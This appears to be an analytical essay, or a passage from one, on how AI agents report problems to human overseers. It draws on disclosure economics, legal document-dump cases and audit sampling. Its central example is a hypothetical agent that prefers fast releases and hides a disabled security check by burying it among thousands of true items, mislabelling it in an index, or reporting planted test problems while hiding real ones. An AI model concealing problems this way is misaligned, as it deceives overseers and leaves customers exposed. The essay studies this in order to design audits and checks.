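The interruption rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous and nobody knows its probability. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1 million units, and the AI's estimates of its probability range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. The expected loss then ranges from 100 units to 0.1. If an interruption causes a loss of 5 units, the AI should interrupt under the highest estimate but not under the lowest. Weighting those two estimates equally gives an expected loss of about 50 units, but almost all of it comes from the higher estimate.

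Past results alone won't show whether an AI's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Even if an AI correctly gives 1,000 separate situations a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, there is a 37% chance that none of them will end in one. The overseer would need to see about 3,000 such situations without a disaster to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and far more to test an estimate of one in 10 million.

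An AI could imagine hundreds of such disasters a day and report them all. A developer could forbid this. Cloudflare, for example, tells its security reviewer not to flag theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions. The company says engineers otherwise get a flood of speculative warnings and quickly learn to ignore them. But some real disasters happen only when several unlikely things go wrong together, and a reviewer with these instructions may not report those risks.

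A fixed rule can handle some of these cases without a probability estimate. Cloudflare fully reviews any change to security-related files, however small. Similarly, an agent could ask before every action it can't undo, as long as such actions are rare enough for the overseer to read each request.

The overseer could also reserve a few places for reports of unlikely disasters. In the attention example, the last two of the 25 daily reports contribute about 8 of the 363 units, so she would lose little by using those places for disasters instead. The AI would have to choose its two best candidates rather than send hundreds. It could also group related disasters and ask her once how to treat the whole group.

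### Whose priorities?

Overseers may disagree about what deserves a report. Turan asked an AI to label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe. An agent that asked about every action not labeled safe would therefore send 80 questions to the cautious reviewer and 38 to the pragmatic one. The three reviewers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less than these personas.

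Interruptions also bother some people more than others. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on notifications, describes a study in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive. So it is reasonable to let each overseer adjust how much an AI reports to her. OpenAI lets software teams do this by giving its code reviewer written instructions.

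But an overseer's preferences shouldn't decide everything, because other people may bear the harm. If an engineer mutes security warnings because she finds them tedious, it's customers whose records could leak. Her employer could set a minimum set of warnings that she can't switch off, or send those warnings to someone else as well.

An AI that learns from its overseer's reactions may also come to report what she likes to hear. Suppose she acts on 90% of warnings about missing tests and 30% of warnings that her design is unsafe, and that acting on a warning prevents 1 unit of harm in the first case and 50 in the second. A warning about the design then prevents 15 units on average, compared with 0.9 for one about missing tests. If training rewards the AI whenever she acts on a warning, the AI will still learn to favour warnings about missing tests.

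Her reactions can also be wrong. About once a week, a Google developer clicked "Not useful" on a check that caught a text-formatting mistake in code. The warnings were all correct, but the developers had misunderstood which formatting codes the function accepted. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. An AI that learned only from the clicks might have dropped the warning instead.

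The overseer could give more useful feedback by choosing among "wrong", "right but unimportant" and "I don't understand". Those answers call for different corrections, and only the first suggests that the AI misjudged the facts. Someone else should investigate a random sample of the warnings she dismissed and separately audit what the AI left out. If many of the dismissed warnings prove correct, the AI should keep sending warnings of that kind, even though she would rather not read them.

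## Could an AI hide a problem by reporting too much?

A good reporting format helps only if the AI is trying to tell its overseer what matters. Suppose training has given a coding agent a strong preference for releasing software on time. The agent never says anything false, but it has noticed the disabled security check and expects that mentioning it will delay Friday's release.

The agent can hide the check without lying, though doing so isn't forthright. If it may choose what is important enough to report, it can send 20 true but minor concerns and leave out the check. If it has to report everything, it can list the check among 5,000 true items, and an overseer who reads 20 of them at random has a 0.4% chance of seeing it.

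A bank that over-reports out of fear could produce the same pile of reports as an AI agent trying to hide a problem, but only the agent would prefer that nobody read them.

### Why a seller might flood a buyer

*Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models deliberate overload with a seller who can't lie and a buyer who can study only two topics in depth. The buyer is already inclined to buy, so learning more can only put her off, and the seller prefers to say nothing. If a law makes him mention the one topic that matters, he surrounds it with irrelevant ones, and she has to spend some effort on each topic to find out whether it is relevant.

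Suppose checking a topic costs the buyer 1 unit and finding the important one is worth 30. With 9 topics, she would need about 5 checks on average, so searching is worthwhile. With 99, she would need about 50, so she doesn't search for it. If she instead studies two topics at random, she has a 2% chance of picking the right one. In Persson's model, the seller sends more and more irrelevant topics as the cost of sending them approaches zero, until the law no longer affects what the buyer does. An AI can write extra items with almost no effort.

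The seller's strategy depends on what the buyer does by default. If she gains 10 units from a good product and loses 30 from a bad one, she buys without learning more when the chance that it is good exceeds 75%. Below 75%, she won't buy unless she learns something encouraging, so the seller keeps his message short and explains it carefully. By analogy, an overseer who lets work proceed unless she objects gives the agent a reason to bury problems. If she must understand the work before it is released, an unreadable report only delays the release. The agent could still dwell on the favourable facts, and the overseer can't study everything this closely.

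Requiring clear language doesn't fully solve the problem, because the seller can complicate the product itself. In Persson's example, a landlord splits the rent into many fees, each easy to understand. An overseer may therefore need to limit the complexity of an agent's work as well as the length of its reports.

She could also announce that she will reject any report above a certain length, which the buyer in the model can't do. But a long report doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a paper on company reports, cites research in which some managers added complexity to give more precise information and others to make the reports harder to understand. Persson mentions an analysis of the ten largest US banks, whose disclosure statements for checking accounts had a median length of 111 pages. The model predicts such long statements, but a simpler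 explanation is that the banks' lawyers were afraid to leave anything out.

Overload can also happen when nobody wants it. When many senders compete for one reader in Persson's model, each ignores the trouble its message causes the others, and the reader eventually stops screening. A single sender acting for all of them would send only the two best messages. A team of sincere AI agents might therefore overwhelm an engineer unless someone coordinates their reports.

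### Taking away some of the choice

Disclosure rules can fall between full discretion and full disclosure. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) showed that limiting a sender's choice of what to disclose can sometimes make the disclosures more informative.

Suppose half of all software releases are sound. A sound release passes each of three tests 80% of the time, and an unsound one passes each 40% of the time. If the agent may choose which one result to show its overseer, it will show a pass whenever it has one, and it will have one for 99% of sound releases and 78% of unsound ones. An overseer who approves every release for which she sees a pass is right about 60% of the time. If she names the test in advance, she is right 70% of the time.

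She could also require short answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the agent has found any disabled security checks. These don't cover problems that nobody anticipated, so she should add a broad question asking whether the agent knows of anything that would make her delay the release. If it does, and it never states a falsehood, it can't say no. If it gives a vague answer, she can hold the release until she gets a clear one.

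*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* discusses asking an AI a similar question, about the side effects of its plan. The AI must either describe them or decide to hide them, and an overseer who could read its internal reasoning would in principle see a decision to hide them. The paper leaves open whether this would work in practice. Without such access, the overseer has to rely on the AI's honesty, and an AI with hidden aims may well lie.

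### What courts do about document dumps

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some parties respond with far more than anyone can read. In *Pass & Seymour, Inc. v. Hubbell Inc.* (2008), a company answered 72 requests with 405,367 pages in 202 unlabelled folders. *Court Orders Party to Explain How Documents Produced in Digital Format* (eDiscovery Law, 2008) reports that the pages were searchable, but the court still found the response inadequate because the company hadn't explained how it normally organised the files.

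Courts can also make the sender sort the documents. In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (2020), a federal court in Tennessee held that a party should have reviewed its search results for relevance before handing them over, and granted some of the requested sanctions. In *Flynn v. Love*, a 2023 case summarised by the law firm Sidley, the judge ordered a party who had dumped a disorganised mass of documents to search his files and identify which documents answered each request.

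Prosecutors generally have more freedom, and don't usually have to point out the helpful documents in a large file they have opened to the defence. One appeals court accepted a file of several hundred million pages, partly because the defence could search it, the prosecutors had indexed important documents, and they were no better placed than the defence to find helpful evidence. But the court warned that prosecutors may not use such a file to hide evidence they know about. An AI that has already found the disabled check is like a prosecutor who knows about the evidence, because it knows where the problem is and its overseer doesn't.

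An index also helps more with clutter than with a dishonest agent. If the agent writes the index, it can file the security check under "minor configuration changes", and that label may be accurate.

### Does a duty not to mislead already forbid burying a fact?

Securities law gives some support for the view that reporting too much can hide a problem. In *McMahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Entertainment* (1990), a federal appeals court judged disclosure by whether it accurately informs buyers, "not by literal truth". *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (Inquirer Business, 2015) explains that, under this doctrine, a company can breach its duty by scattering facts through a long document so that a reasonable investor misses their combined importance. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has also argued in a court brief that a company can mislead investors by omitting a fact even if it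 is publicly available elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI agent can't excuse a misleading summary by pointing to a complete log.

But courts don't treat every obscure disclosure as misleading. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020), a Delaware court would treat scattered facts as misleading only if there was a reasonable danger that shareholders would fail to see how they fitted together. In another case, a court accepted information in an appendix because the main document referred to it throughout.

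Extending the duty to matters of emphasis can also encourage over-reporting. Any list of 20 items drawn from 5,000 omits nearly everything, and after an accident an investigator can call almost any omission misleading. If training punishes the AI each time this happens, the AI has a reason to go back to reporting everything. American courts adopted the materiality standard partly to avoid this kind of over-reporting.

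Intent affects which legal claim a shareholder can bring. In a typical claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, the shareholder must show that the company meant to deceive or recklessly disregarded the truth (*Grossman v. Waste Management, Inc.*, 1984). New York State courts don't treat certain claims over misleading offering documents as fraud, so investors don't have to meet the stricter pleading rules for fraud.

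It makes sense to judge an AI's report by its effect and to consider intent when choosing the remedy. The report failed, whatever the cause, if a competent person reading for the usual amount of time would wrongly conclude that the release was safe. Better training in ranking may be enough if the AI merely misjudged the problem, but if it buried the problem on purpose, its overseer has reason to doubt all its other rankings too.

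### What a log can and can't show

Counting an AI's reports won't reliably reveal whether it is hiding something. *Friend or Foe (2025)* presents an economic model of delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown. In the model, the misaligned AI sends the same overall mix of messages as the aligned one, so the overseer has to examine what the messages are based on.

If a complete log is kept beneath the short list, and it contains a failed security test that the agent ran on Tuesday, an investigator can establish that the agent had the evidence before Friday's release. She can't establish from the log alone that the agent understood the evidence or chose to hide it. The log's completeness also depends on who or what writes it, which is another reason to have the surrounding software do so. If nobody examines the log, a problem can stay hidden in it as it would in a document dump.

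### Auditing what the AI didn't raise

Lawyers can use an "elusion test" to check excluded documents without reading all of them. A reviewer takes a random sample of the documents that a party doesn't plan to hand over and counts how many are relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that found such a test reasonable and required the party to hand over any relevant documents in the sample.

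Suppose an AI leaves 10,000 items off its short list and 1% of them, or 100, are important. An auditor who picks 300 of the 10,000 at random should find about three important ones. The chance that all 300 are unimportant is roughly 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is important.

| Important items among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one |
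|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

The audit is good at catching widespread omission but would probably miss a single serious problem. To have a 95% chance of including one particular item, the auditor would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000. If the AI hid one item in a new batch of 10,000 every day, daily samples of 300 would take about 100 days to reach a 95% chance of including at least one of the hidden items.

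Finding nothing important in a sample of 300 items is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of all items are important, but there could still be nearly 100 of them. The auditor must also recognise important items when she sees them. If she recognises only half, her chance of detecting a problem in the first row falls from 95% to 78%.

The auditor can do better by sampling the riskiest categories more heavily. Suppose 500 of the items concern security, and she checks 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,500. Her chance of including a single hidden security problem rises from 3% to 40%, but her chance of including a problem elsewhere falls to about 1%. She or the software should assign the categories, since the agent might put a security problem in a different category.

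An audit of only the discarded items can make the AI look better than it is, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. Suppose the AI raises 100 items and misses 100 important ones. If everything it raised was important, it found half of the important items, but if only 40 of the raised items were important, it found 40 out of 140, or 29%. The auditor therefore needs to sample the raised items too.

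Someone independent should do the checking. In the elusion tests that Sidley describes, the party that produced the documents also reviews the sample, so it judges its own omissions. The tests also have no agreed passing score. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a court that required parties to disclose what share of the relevant documents they had found but declined to set a minimum.

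### Planting problems with known answers

Random audits are inefficient for rare problems, so an overseer can also plant test problems in the agent's work. If she plants 50 that look serious but are harmless, and the agent raises 45, its measured sensitivity is 90%. With only 50 tests, the true figure could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%.

Planted problems can also show whether the agent is failing to report problems or the engineer is failing to act on them. If the agent reports 45 of the 50 but the engineer acts on only 10, most of the failures happen after the agent has reported. The agent may be burying the problems, or the engineer may have too much to read. Comparing where the agent ranks planted problems with where it ranks trivial ones would help show which.

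The results apply only to problems like those in the test. Designers can't plant kinds of danger they haven't imagined, and if the agent can tell planted problems from real ones, it may report the planted ones and still hide the real ones. Tests also take up attention, and someone has to remove the planted problems before engineers spend time repairing them.

### Asking a second system to rank the same items

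A second AI can rank the whole log and show the overseer only the items it ranks very differently from the first AI. Screening then takes much less work, so a flood of trivial items is less likely to hide a serious one. But a copy of the same AI would add little, because it would probably miss the same problems and share the first one's preference for fast releases.

Giving the two systems opposite goals may help. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), competition between two senders gives each a reason to disclose more to a reader with limited attention, a reason that a single sender lacks. However, the reader in that model chooses between the senders, so the result fits two AIs with rival plans better than one AI checking another.

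When two AIs argue opposite sides, the rules for presenting their evidence also matter. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which one-fifth of the true measurements of a quantity are 9 and the rest are 4, so the average is 5. Suppose two opposed advocates each hold 100 such measurements, and one shows only its 20 nines while the other shows only its 80 fours. If every measurement has equal weight, the reader still gets the right average. If each advocate gets half of her attention, however little it shows, she gets 6.5. An overseer should therefore be wary of giving two AIs equal space to fill with their best examples. The example also assumes that the advocates are truly opposed, which two AIs from the same developer may not be.

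Even when a debate is honest and the verdict is correct, the debaters can have some freedom to steer what the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one AI makes claims and another challenges inaccurate ones. The first AI can choose among acceptable claims to pursue an unrelated aim, and the small effects of these choices add up over many rounds. As a partial remedy, the challenger looks for discrepancies that persist across rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

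An overseer could do the same with an agent's rankings. One security problem near the bottom of the list may be an honest misjudgement. But if the second system finds over several months that the agent consistently ranks problems lower when they would delay a release, the overseer has evidence of a bias that no single report would have revealed.
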